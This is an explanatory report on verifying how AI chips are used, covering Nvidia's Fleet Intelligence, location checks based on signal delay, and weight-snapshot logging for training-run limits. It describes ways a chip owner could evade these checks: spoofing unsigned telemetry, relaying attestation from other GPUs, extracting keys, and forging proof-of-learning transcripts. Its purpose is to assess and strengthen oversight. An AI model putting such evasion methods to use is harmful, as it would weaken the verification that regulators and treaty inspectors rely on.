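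Counters that only go up help against truncation and against restoring a device to an earlier state, but their protection depends on the hardware. *Hello Again* (2026) reports weaknesses in the flash memory chips that store such counters in computers, including a leak of the key that protects them in one manufacturer's chips. It also reports faults in how Intel and AMD systems used the counters. The AMD fault exposed systems even when the memory chip had no flaw. The researchers used these weaknesses to guess the PINs that protect Windows computers.

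A counter can also help reveal a stolen signing key. If the real chip is still reporting, its entry number 5,000 will differ from the thief's, and a verifier who sees both will know something is wrong. An attacker who owns the chip would avoid this by stopping it from reporting.

### One identity in two places

A verifier can look for the same device identifier in two places at once. If data centres in Texas and Norway both return answers from GPU 8372 within the same second, somebody has copied its identity or is relaying its answers. This check works against an owner who uses one stolen key for many machines, but not against one who uses each stolen key to replace the reports of only one chip.

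To catch that, the verifier needs a way to recognise the hardware without relying on the key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying a GPU by its memory timing, which varies slightly between devices, and its location in the network. This needs no special hardware and no key from Nvidia. The method is meant for customers who rent a GPU and want to know whether it is the same one as before. An owner who controls the computer and the network could try to pass the measurements on to a different GPU, so a treaty verifier would want the method tested against a hostile owner before relying on it.

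Attestation does not show where a machine is. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". *Proof of Cloud* (2025) would add proof that a machine is in a data centre whose operator has little economic incentive to tamper with it, and *TEE Anchor* would have an organisation vouch for its machines. A separate effort, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a provider has particular processors. According to the Ritual review, checking every processor this way does not scale, though treaty inspectors may have to visit and count the chips anyway.

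All these proposals move trust from the chip to whoever runs the building. They could work when an AI company rents its chips from an independent cloud provider, because the provider would have to join in the deception. If the company owns the building, its endorsement is no more trustworthy than its log. The same problem arises if a state runs both the company and the provider, or can give the provider secret orders.

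### Looking for traces

Inspectors could also examine the machines for signs of an attack. They may find none after TEE.fail, because the attacker can remove the equipment for good once they have the key. Prising open a GPU's package is more likely to leave marks. An enclosure that erases the keys inside when someone opens it would leave the owner without a key to steal.

If an attack leaves marks, inspectors need to check only a sample of GPUs. Suppose an owner wants to hide a training run on 1,000 of 10,000 GPUs and has to break into each of the 1,000 to get its key. An inspector who picks 29 GPUs at random has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of those 1,000. If the inspector recognises the marks only half the time, the sample has to be about twice as large. Checking more GPUs does not help if the attack leaves no marks.

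The verifier would then have to catch the attack while it was going on. Sandia's rule for nuclear cameras is that the time between pictures must be shorter than the quickest theft. To catch an attack as fast as the one Goodin reports, a camera would have to take a picture at least every three minutes. The pictures would show somebody working on an open server, but a technician replacing a faulty memory module would look the same. The verifier could treat every serviced server as suspect until an inspector had given it a new key, but large data centres replace parts often, so this would take a lot of inspectors' time.

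## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence: what today's AI chips sign

Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, is the closest thing in use today to a usage record for AI chips. It collects power, temperature, utilisation and error data from data-centre GPUs, and on newer models it also checks the firmware. Nvidia designed it to help companies find faulty or idle chips, but now also offers it as a tool against smuggling, where the company reporting the data may have a reason to lie.

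### From optional tool to requirement

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules through other countries. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) says that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, in shipments ranging from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), US prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that one intermediary had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that about $510 million of equipment went to China within a few weeks in 2025.

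In response, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A House committee passed it in March 2026. In early December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

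Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline it. Nvidia made it generally available for free in May 2026. By early November, the company reportedly required new cloud partners in South-East Asia to enrol. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that official partners get preferred access to scarce chips, which gives Nvidia some leverage.

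On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. It described the service as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. The service covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then. As TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, Nvidia did not give a starting date or explain how an audit would establish location. It also announced no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

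### What the chip signs

The customer installs a program called an agent on each server that contains GPUs. The agent collects data from Nvidia's management software and other sources on the server and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can view its whole fleet. According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the data includes GPU serial numbers, the server's public internet address, clock speeds, memory use and memory errors.

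The firmware check works differently, as Nvidia described when it released the service. The agent asks the GPU for signed measurements of its firmware and configuration and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service. That service compares them with reference values that Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day or whenever the customer asks. Nvidia mentions a chip signature only for these measurements. The agent supplies the power, temperature and utilisation figures and the server's internet address.

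| Data | Source | Does the GPU sign them? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements of firmware and configuration | The GPU | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Power, temperature, utilisation, clock speeds, errors | The agent on the host | Nvidia describes no signature |
| Serial number and firmware version as listed in the inventory | The agent on the host | Nvidia describes no signature |
| Internet address | The agent on the host | Nvidia describes no signature |
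| "Compute zone", a label for a group of servers | Whoever enrols the server | No |

Press accounts that present the whole feed as cryptographically verified therefore go further than Nvidia does. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* also misleadingly refers to a mandatory "hardware installation", but customers install software. Nvidia's phrase "identity and location" combines two claims that need different evidence. A signature can support the identity of a Blackwell GPU, but Nvidia's description of the signed data includes nothing about the GPU's location.

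Fleet Intelligence can collect readings from Hopper GPUs, the older generation that includes the H100 and H200, but it does not attest them, so they do not get even the firmware check. This is a limit of the service, since the H100 can sign attestation reports for Nvidia's Confidential Computing. The gap matters for smuggling because alleged cases involve Hopper chips. In a June 2026 letter to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a case involving $160 million of exports and attempted exports of H100s and H200s.

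The firmware measurements therefore follow the IAEA's rule of authenticating data at the source, but the usage readings pass unsigned through a computer the owner controls.

### What the owner can misreport

The agent runs under the owner's administrator account. Nvidia's *Usage*, the agent's manual, gives the commands for stopping it, removing its enrolment or saving data to a local file without a network connection. A sample configuration from Nvidia turns off event reporting, leaves out one group of measurements and sends the traffic through a proxy, an intermediate computer that forwards it. These are ordinary options for a company managing its own machines, but they also make it easy to omit data.

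Faking entries is not much harder. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, and an owner could alter the code and run its own version. The agent gets many of its readings from DCGM, Nvidia's program for managing GPUs, at a configurable network address. Without changing the agent, an owner could write a program that imitates DCGM, point the agent to it, and report a GPU as idle while it trains a model at full power. The daily attestation would still pass because the GPU's firmware is genuine.

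The agent identifies itself to Nvidia's service with a credential that it receives at enrolment and stores on the server. The credential shows which customer account sent the data, but not that a GPU produced the data, and an owner could copy the credential to another machine.

Fleet Intelligence protects records better once they reach Nvidia, because the owner can't edit them there. Each upload is in effect an anchor, with Nvidia as the outside party. If an owner stops the agent, Nvidia still has the record up to that point. But customers can download reports from the service, and an owner could edit one before giving it to an auditor. BIS could prevent that kind of split view by getting the data directly from Nvidia. That wouldn't help a foreign government that doesn't trust Nvidia, since Nvidia runs the service and holds the only copy outside the owner's control.

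A pass from the attestation service shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU, running approved firmware, answered the request. It is good evidence that a seller hasn't passed off counterfeit or modified chips, provided nobody has extracted the GPU's key. It doesn't show that the GPU is in the server named on the dashboard, because an owner could use another GPU's answer, as TEE.fail demonstrated.

### Location from signal delay

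The internet address that the agent collects is weak evidence of location, since an owner can route the traffic through another country. Signal delay is harder to fake. Exame cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that Nvidia had found a way to estimate a chip's country from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia hasn't said whether audits will use this method.

In the version that Grunewald describes, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an authenticated reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The reply has to make the journey back, so each millisecond of total delay allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres:

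maximum distance = ½ × delay × speed in fibre

If a landmark in Singapore checks a chip that its owner says is just across the border in Malaysia, and the reply arrives after 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Any time the chip spends on signing adds to the delay, so a chip that took 20 milliseconds to sign would appear up to 2,000 kilometres farther away. The verifier would have to know the normal signing time and allow for it.

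The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply rules out distant locations. A slow reply could come from a chip nearby or far away. The landmark must measure the delay itself, because the owner could make an agent on the host report any number. The chip must also sign the reply, or a computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip in China. The signature doesn't prevent this if the owner has extracted the chip's key.

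Satellite navigation is no substitute because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. According to Transformer, IAPS estimated that a delay-based system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers have already demonstrated the method with H100s, using servers rented from Google. IAPS thought a firmware update could bring it into use in as little as six months. Critics say major changes to a chip's architecture take two or three years, but that objection applies only if the chips' existing keys turn out to be unsuitable.

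### Checking a GPU without Nvidia's key

Many rented GPUs offer customers no attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports tests of its memory-timing fingerprint on five such GPUs. The test program measures how long each of a GPU's many small processing units takes to fetch data from different parts of memory.

On one GPU, the researchers repeated the measurement 358 times over six hours at full load. The typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025 percent of the average access time. They then used only the shape of the pattern to tell two chips apart, and assigned all 358 units on the two chips to the correct one. The chips were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which already differ in their number of units, so this result doesn't show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model. For that, the researchers rely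 on earlier work by others.

The measurements also reveal the type of chip. On a B200, from the Blackwell generation, the units divided into two groups of 74, and reaching memory on the other half of the chip took about 30 extra cycles. An H200 divided into two groups of 66, and an older V100 showed no division. A provider that billed for a B200 and supplied a V100 would have difficulty hiding the substitution.

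The first attempt to check location measured delays from a rented machine, supposedly in Sofia, to 30 reference points around the world. The tightest limit was a radius of 3,168 kilometres. The test ruled out nine of eleven false locations. The two left were Reykjavik and Sofia's own row in the researchers' table, so the number of false locations depends on whether that row is counted. Measuring in the other direction worked much better. For this test, 169 volunteer-run probes timed their connections to the B200 machine. The researchers discarded one probe that reported an impossibly short delay, probably because its registered position was wrong. The others placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all eleven false locations. The nearest probe recorded a delay of 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 79 kilometres. A V100 farther from any probe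 was placed within 270 kilometres of its declared site.

The same work argues that the fingerprint also defeats relays, because a machine placed near the probes to stand in for a distant chip would have a different fingerprint. But the probes time the connection to a network port, while the GPU measures its own memory with its own clock. A hostile provider could therefore put the port in Sofia, forward the customer's program to a GPU thousands of kilometres away, and pass both tests. The researchers say that their method suits cooperative hosts, and that someone with physical control can cut the power or refuse to run the program.

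### Silence from a chip

Fleet Intelligence will seldom show a GPU reporting from a city where it is banned, because a smuggler would not enrol a stolen chip. It is more useful for showing which GPUs have failed to report. If Nvidia's sales records list 5,000 GPUs for a provider and only 4,200 are reporting, somebody has to account for the other 800.

Ordinary gaps in reporting can hide deliberate ones, as with the radio reports from nuclear seals. Suppose 50 of a provider's 5,000 GPUs are offline on a typical day. The provider could send 40 GPUs to China and, for a while, pass them off as ordinary outages. But a chip under repair usually comes back online, so one that has not reported for two months stands out. If the provider said the chip had broken, an inspector could ask to see it.

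This works only if a rule states how often each chip must report and what happens when it doesn't. Fleet Intelligence cannot itself penalize a missed report, because it cannot disable a GPU. A government could instead refuse to let the provider buy more chips.

### Back doors and customer trust

The limits on Fleet Intelligence are partly deliberate. In the summer of 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking Nvidia's processors, Chinese authorities questioned whether the chips were secure. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). When it introduced the monitoring software, Nvidia repeated that its GPUs contain no kill switches, backdoors or tracking hardware.

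Transformer notes that a delay-based location check needs neither a kill switch nor a back door, and the Chip Security Act doesn't call for either. The commercial worry is that foreign customers may not care about the difference and turn to suppliers such as Huawei. In July 2025, industry groups called the tracking requirements burdensome and urged Congress to study their feasibility first.

Nvidia has tried to reassure customers with an agent that only reads data and whose code they can inspect. Hosts of treaty seismographs could read the data but not change them, whereas Fleet Intelligence lets the owner change everything except the signed measurements. Nvidia could keep this openness and provide stronger evidence by having the GPU sign its usage readings before the agent collects them. Customers would still have to trust the firmware inside the GPU, which the agent's source code does not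 reveal.

Warren wants every chip that leaves the country to carry a tag that shows where it goes. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, hopes that location checks will keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Whether the Chip Security Act achieves this depends heavily on how the Commerce Department writes its rule. If "inventory monitoring" includes owner-controlled software, a provider could comply while reporting false locations. A rule requiring signed replies to landmark servers would be much harder to evade.

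### Inspectors on site

Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers after delivery to check that chips are still where they should be. Inspectors can find a GPU that has stopped reporting, or discover that the building named on the dashboard is empty. Visits can also fail. In their March 2026 complaint, prosecutors allege that the accused used replica servers to deceive inspectors.

Inspection visits and attestation cover some of each other's weaknesses. An inspector who plugs a trusted computer into a server and sends each GPU a fresh random number will expose a replica, because an empty case cannot sign the number. But the inspector would have to check that the server was not passing the request to GPUs elsewhere, perhaps by disconnecting it from the network first. Hopper GPUs would need a separate attestation tool, since Fleet Intelligence does not cover them.

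A correct count on the day of a visit doesn't show where the chips were before or who has been using them. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips for its data centres, has been under investigation in the United States and Singapore for more than a year over suspected diversion, which it denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one".

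### What the chips were computing

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips by renting time on them in another country. US rules against this took effect on 19 November 2026, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide. Fleet Intelligence helps little here, because a GPU in Malaysia reports the same location whoever is renting it.

Even accurate readings would reveal little about what the GPUs were computing. A thousand GPUs at full power for a month might be training one large model or answering questions for thousands of customers. Utilisation shows how busy a chip was, and traffic between GPUs might help distinguish training from answering questions, but Nvidia collects these figures to find bottlenecks and faults. The signed measurements can't distinguish these uses, because they describe the firmware and stay the same whether the GPU is training, answering questions or idle.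 A verifier who wants to check a limit on training needs a record that depends on the model being trained.

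## Weight snapshots: a log tied to the training run

Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and an AI chip must hold some of them in memory while it works. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a hash of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would later ask the chips' owner what training had produced those weights, to check compliance with a rule such as a cap on the computation in one training run or a ban on certain training data.

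### Why usage figures do not identify a workload

A counter can show that a chip was busy, but many kinds of work keep a chip equally busy. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between measuring how much computation took place, telling AI work from other work, and verifying details such as which data went into a model. An accurate counter is enough only for the first of these.

Power readings have the same limit. Ansari cites an estimate that training BLOOM, a large language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A climate or molecular simulation could draw the same power for just as long. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

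Software can do better by combining several measurements. Ansari reports that classifiers using power, network traffic, memory traffic and chip utilisation identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. At that rate, they would misclassify about 500 jobs in a data centre running 10,000. The operators in those tests had no reason to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who do. O'Gara and colleagues expect cheats to add irrelevant calculations or split a job among several providers.

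Even a perfect classifier of hardware use could not always tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one, because the two can use the same hardware in the same way. Shavit points out that they may differ only in their code and data.

### A snapshot at a random moment

Large models do not fit in the memory of one chip, so developers divide the weights among many chips. Each chip holds a piece, called a shard, and updates it after every training step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware records the shard as follows:

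1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the chip and freezes its work briefly.
2. It sends a copy of the shard, ω, to the server, where the owner stores it.
3. It computes the hash h = H(ω).
4. It either writes h to memory on the chip that only the firmware can change, or signs h and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

Snapshots have to come at random times because an owner who knew when the next one was due could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, so the owner's trade secrets stay protected. But the owner has to store the copied shard, since no other data will match the hash.

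If the chip sends its hashes to a server, it cannot resume work after a snapshot until the server acknowledges receipt. An owner who cuts the connection therefore stops the chip at its next snapshot. Fleet Intelligence does not stop chips that stop reporting. Storing the hashes on the chip suits data centres with no outside connection, but the verifier learns nothing until somebody examines the chip.

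To prevent the owner from replacing the logging firmware, chips would accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and the manufacturer would have to refuse to sign any version without the logging function. Shavit notes that Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs. The chip would also have to reject versions signed before this rule took effect. Otherwise an owner could run an old version for months and update just before an inspection. A manufacturer that colluded with the owner could still sign firmware with a hidden way to turn the logging off.

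### Matching a hash to a training run

A verifier can learn almost nothing from a shard alone, because it is a long list of numbers from an unknown model. The owner also has to supply a training transcript, which Shavit writes as {M, D, W}. M is the settings needed to repeat the run, including the random seed. D is the training data in the order it was used. W is the checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model that the owner saved during training.

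The transcript contains the owner's most valuable secrets, so Shavit proposes checking it on a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The owner first gives the verifier hashes of the transcript, which commit the owner to one account of the run. The owner then loads the real data into the cluster, which checks the data against the hashes, re-runs part of the training and reports only a pass or a fail.

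Even with identical settings, the re-run will not reproduce the shard exactly, because chips introduce tiny differences in arithmetic that grow as training continues. Comparing hashes would not show whether the two shards are close, since any change to a shard gives an unrelated hash. The cluster therefore uses the hash to confirm that the owner has supplied the original shard, then compares that shard with the recomputed one, allowing a small difference.

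Once the transcript passes verification, the same cluster can test whether the run broke a rule. It could add up the computation used, search a sample of the data for forbidden material, or measure how well the finished model performs on an agreed test. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

An owner could still try to disguise one forbidden run as several permitted ones by claiming that each began where the last one ended. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed. A half-trained model presented as a starting point would then fail, because no seed would produce it.

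### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one incriminating snapshot, so they can check a random sample of the chips. Shavit's formula for the number of chips, s, that they must inspect in each monitoring period can be written in two steps:

q = (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

s = (Tₘ / T) × log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

The quantity q is the probability that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the forbidden run. The table defines the other symbols and applies the formula to two cases.

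| Symbol | Meaning | Shavit's example | A larger run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Operations in a run that the rule is meant to catch | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| a | Operations one chip can do in a day (here an Nvidia H100) | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| T | Length of the run in days | 30 | 30 |
| C | Number of chips the owner has | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
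| Tₘ | Length of the monitoring period in days | 30 | 30 |
| p | Required probability of catching the run | 90% | 90% |
| H / (a × T) | Chips the run needs | about 3,800 | about 193,000 |
| q | Probability that one inspected chip holds evidence | 3.6% | 18.3% |
| s | Chips to inspect every 30 days | about 63 | about 12 |

In Shavit's example, the training run uses 3.8 percent of the owner's chips. Each chip takes snapshots at random times, on average once every ten days, so it has about a 95 percent chance of taking at least one in 30 days. Multiplying the two figures gives q, the probability that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run, which is about 3.6 percent. The probability that 63 inspected chips all lack evidence is 0.964 to the 63rd power, or just under 10 percent.

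The last column is calculated with the same formula and, like Shavit's example, assumes that every log is honest and that the verifier knows about every chip. The larger run needs fewer inspections because it uses almost a fifth of the chips, so inspectors come across one of its chips sooner.

An owner could try to hide the run by using fewer chips for longer. Spread over a year, Shavit's example needs only 314 chips, but the inspectors get about twelve chances to find one of them. His table lists 771 required inspections a year, which is still about 63 every 30 days. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to as much as 100 times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for a shorter time does not help the owner either, because the total number of snapshots stays the same and they are spread over more chips.

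The 90 percent guarantee applies to runs of at least twice H. A snapshot from the first half of such a run does not prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped at the limit. With a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 12 inspections a month would therefore give a 90 percent chance of catching a run that reached 10²⁷. A verifier who wants tighter enforcement can set H to half the limit, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

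Smaller runs are much harder to find. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, among 100,000 chips would take about 24,300 inspections a year, or one for every four chips, according to Shavit's table. Faster chips also make a run harder to find, because it then occupies fewer of them.

Several companies might also contribute a few chips each to one run, perhaps on their government's orders. Shavit proposes sampling all their chips as one fleet. He assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations. Sampling would then take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

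The formula does not account for how snapshots may slow training. When a chip freezes to take a snapshot, the other chips in the same training run may have to wait for it. If each of 193,000 chips takes a snapshot every ten days, the run has one about every 4.5 seconds. Taking snapshots a tenth as often would make the interval about 45 seconds, but inspectors would then have to check about 45 chips a month instead of 12.

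### Checking the chip as well as its log

An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its signatures and firmware checks, so Shavit does not rely on the chip's remote reports. He argues, however, that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from a later examination, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging.

An inspector would check that the chip's serial number matches the one requested, read the snapshot hashes, and look for signs of tampering with the logging mechanism. A matching serial number also shows that the owner has not sold the chip. If the owner did not want inspectors in its data centre, it could send the chips to a neutral site. Servers are easy to remove, and the owner could take out the disks first.

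An owner who trains a forbidden model either leaves a snapshot of it in the log or damages the chip by breaking in to falsify the log. In the second case, the formula uses the inspector's chance of recognising the damage instead of the chance that the chip took a snapshot. In Shavit's example, an inspector who recognises the damage a tenth of the time needs to check about 600 chips a month.

Shavit wrote this two years before the TEE.fail attack, which extracted keys from server processors but not from GPUs, and which may leave no detectable damage. He also suggests that an AI chip without the necessary security features could be permanently joined to a server processor that does the logging. That would put the log's signing key in the kind of processor that TEE.fail attacked.

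Checking transcripts would not expose an owner who had stolen the chips' keys. The owner could train a small, permitted model on a few chips and use the keys to sign hashes of that model's weights as the logs of other chips, which would be training the forbidden model. The transcript would be genuine and would pass every test. The sampling formula therefore depends on the physical examination as much as on the snapshots.

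### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Even if the keys are safe, the verifier still has to know that a transcript is true. Shavit built on proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced for other purposes in *Proof-of-Learning*. It was meant to let developers prove that they had trained a model, so that a thief with a copy could not claim to have trained it, and to let companies that distribute training among outside workers check the work.

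Most training uses stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the computer takes a random batch of data, measures the model's error on it, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Anyone with the old weights, the batch and the settings can repeat a step, but working backwards from the finished weights to earlier ones is difficult. The developer's proof consists of a checkpoint every k steps, the batches used in between, signatures of the data, and the settings.

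A verifier can check the record without repeating the whole run. It takes one checkpoint, trains for k steps on the recorded batches, and accepts the segment if the result is within a set distance of the next checkpoint. To reduce computation, Jia and colleagues proposed checking only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, because they expected a fake record to contain unusually big jumps. Their analysis and experiments suggested that faking a record would take at least as much computation as honest training.

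Zhang, Liu and colleagues soon disputed this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), reporting that someone who had only the final model and the training data could construct a valid-looking proof with much less computation. The attack alters data until training on it appears to lead to the desired weights, so the attacker does not need to find the batches that really produced the model.

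In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included several of the method's inventors, re-examined both claims. They could not get one of the attacks by Zhang and colleagues to work. Another had succeeded in a test that allowed a model to differ by 10 percent after 100 steps, but they found that a verifier could block it by choosing stricter settings. They then found new attacks that worked under different settings and needed a fraction of the computation of the earlier ones.

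Fang and colleagues traced the weakness partly to the tolerance for error. Because honest re-runs differ slightly, the verifier has to accept approximate matches, and a forger can hide false steps within that margin. Setting the margin correctly would require an exact model of how small hardware errors affect training, which nobody has. Checking only the largest changes also let a forger influence which parts of the record the verifier examined. They concluded that nobody can design a provably robust check until researchers understand the mathematics of training better.

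Treaty verification is harder still, because an owner who has broken a treaty knows the true history of the run and can use it to construct a false one. The owner may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training. The thief whom Jia and colleagues had in mind has the finished model and the training data, but not the random choices made during the run, and wants to avoid the cost of training. Shavit calls a proof that would satisfy a treaty verifier a proof-of-training-transcript, and he left it as an open problem.

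The verifier has an advantage because the owner has to submit a transcript without knowing how the verifier will test it. Shavit suggests that verifiers could keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Owners might then be deterred even if no single test were certain to work.

### Committing to the data in advance

It is easier to invent a training history for a model that already exists than to commit to a false one beforehand. Shavit therefore suggests that the chip's firmware log a hash of the settings and training data before a run starts. The owner does not yet know what weights the firmware will later record in a snapshot, so it cannot prepare a false dataset that leads to them.

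Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed this idea in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their goal, proof-of-training-data, is to convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular model. They derive the random seed for the run from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁) || H(d₂) || … || H(dₙ) || r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the items in the dataset, and r is a random number the owner chooses so it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing a single item changes the seed and the whole order. An owner who trained on forbidden data and later declared a harmless dataset would have to explain why the checkpoints do not fit that dataset's order.

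The verifier can detect the order because a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorisation of d = average error on unseen data − error on d

For data from one segment of the run, the value usually jumps at the checkpoint right after that segment and then declines slowly. The jump is missing if the owner invented a checkpoint or trained on other data instead. This test only requires running the model on a small sample of the data, so a verifier can apply it to every segment and reserve re-training, which takes more computation, for suspicious ones.

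The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Choi and colleagues trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then imitated several kinds of fraud.

| Fraud | What the researchers did | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two runs | Switched from one run to another after the ninth checkpoint | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data from before the switch |
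| Invented checkpoints | Filled the gap between two real checkpoints with averages of them | No memorisation of the data claimed for the invented checkpoints |
| Leaving out declared data | Skipped 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment | Too little memorisation in a 1 percent sample of the data |
| Adding undeclared data | Added 5 percent of computer code, or 50 percent of ordinary text, to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, which re-training the segment confirmed |

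With a 1 percent sample, the new tests require about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training, not counting any re-training. In the models Choi and colleagues tested, which had up to one billion weights, the memory effect was stronger in larger models but weaker towards the end of training.

Training on undeclared data is the hardest of these frauds to detect, because the verifier cannot test whether a model has memorized data the verifier has never seen. Choi and colleagues admit that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. This matters little for a cap on computation, since it hardly changes the total, but much more for a ban on particular data, such as instructions for making weapons.

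The commitment also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because those results do not exist when the run starts and the owner cannot hash them in advance. Developers now use reinforcement learning for an important part of training leading models, and a rule might apply specifically to that part. For ordinary data that arrives in large batches, the owner can compute a new seed for each batch.

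Shavit helped write both the tests and the proposal that needs them. Choi and colleagues describe the tests as a starting point for others to attack, and they do not prove that the method is secure. An owner might combine several frauds so that each conceals the others, or use a lower learning rate than it reports so that suspicious changes in the weights look smaller.

### Tests up to 2026

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) adapts these ideas to scientific research, where one scientist trains a model and another checks the work. The first scientist saves checkpoints throughout the run and, at the end of each pass through the data, adds one hash covering that pass to a tamper-evident ledger. Only after the hash is recorded, a random draw picks the segments the verifier will re-run. The draw can use a value that did not exist when the scientist committed to the checkpoints,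 such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The scientist keeps the chosen segments and deletes the rest, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

This removes one weakness that Fang and colleagues found, because a forger can no longer steer the verifier towards harmless segments. If a forger invents a share x of the segments and the verifier checks k of them, the probability of catching at least one is at least

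1 − (1 − x)^k

If 30 percent of a training run's segments are invented and ten are checked at random, the chance of finding at least one invented segment is about 97 percent. The reasoning is the same as in Shavit's inspection of chips.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether statistics about each training step could replace re-running segments of the training. The verifier trains a reference model and compares its statistics with those of the submitted run. This exposed strong tampering with the training steps, but invented runs that reused genuine statistics got past every statistical detector they tried and were caught only by re-running segments.

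The tested models had 100,000 to 500,000 weights, and GPT-2 is about 250 times larger than the largest of them. The system wrongly rejected up to 4.4 percent of honest runs, so under a treaty, a failed test would have to lead to a closer examination before anyone alleged cheating. Verification also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once, mainly because of the reference run. Re-running segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. A treaty verifier could not do a reference run for every large model, but would not need one to re-run segments.

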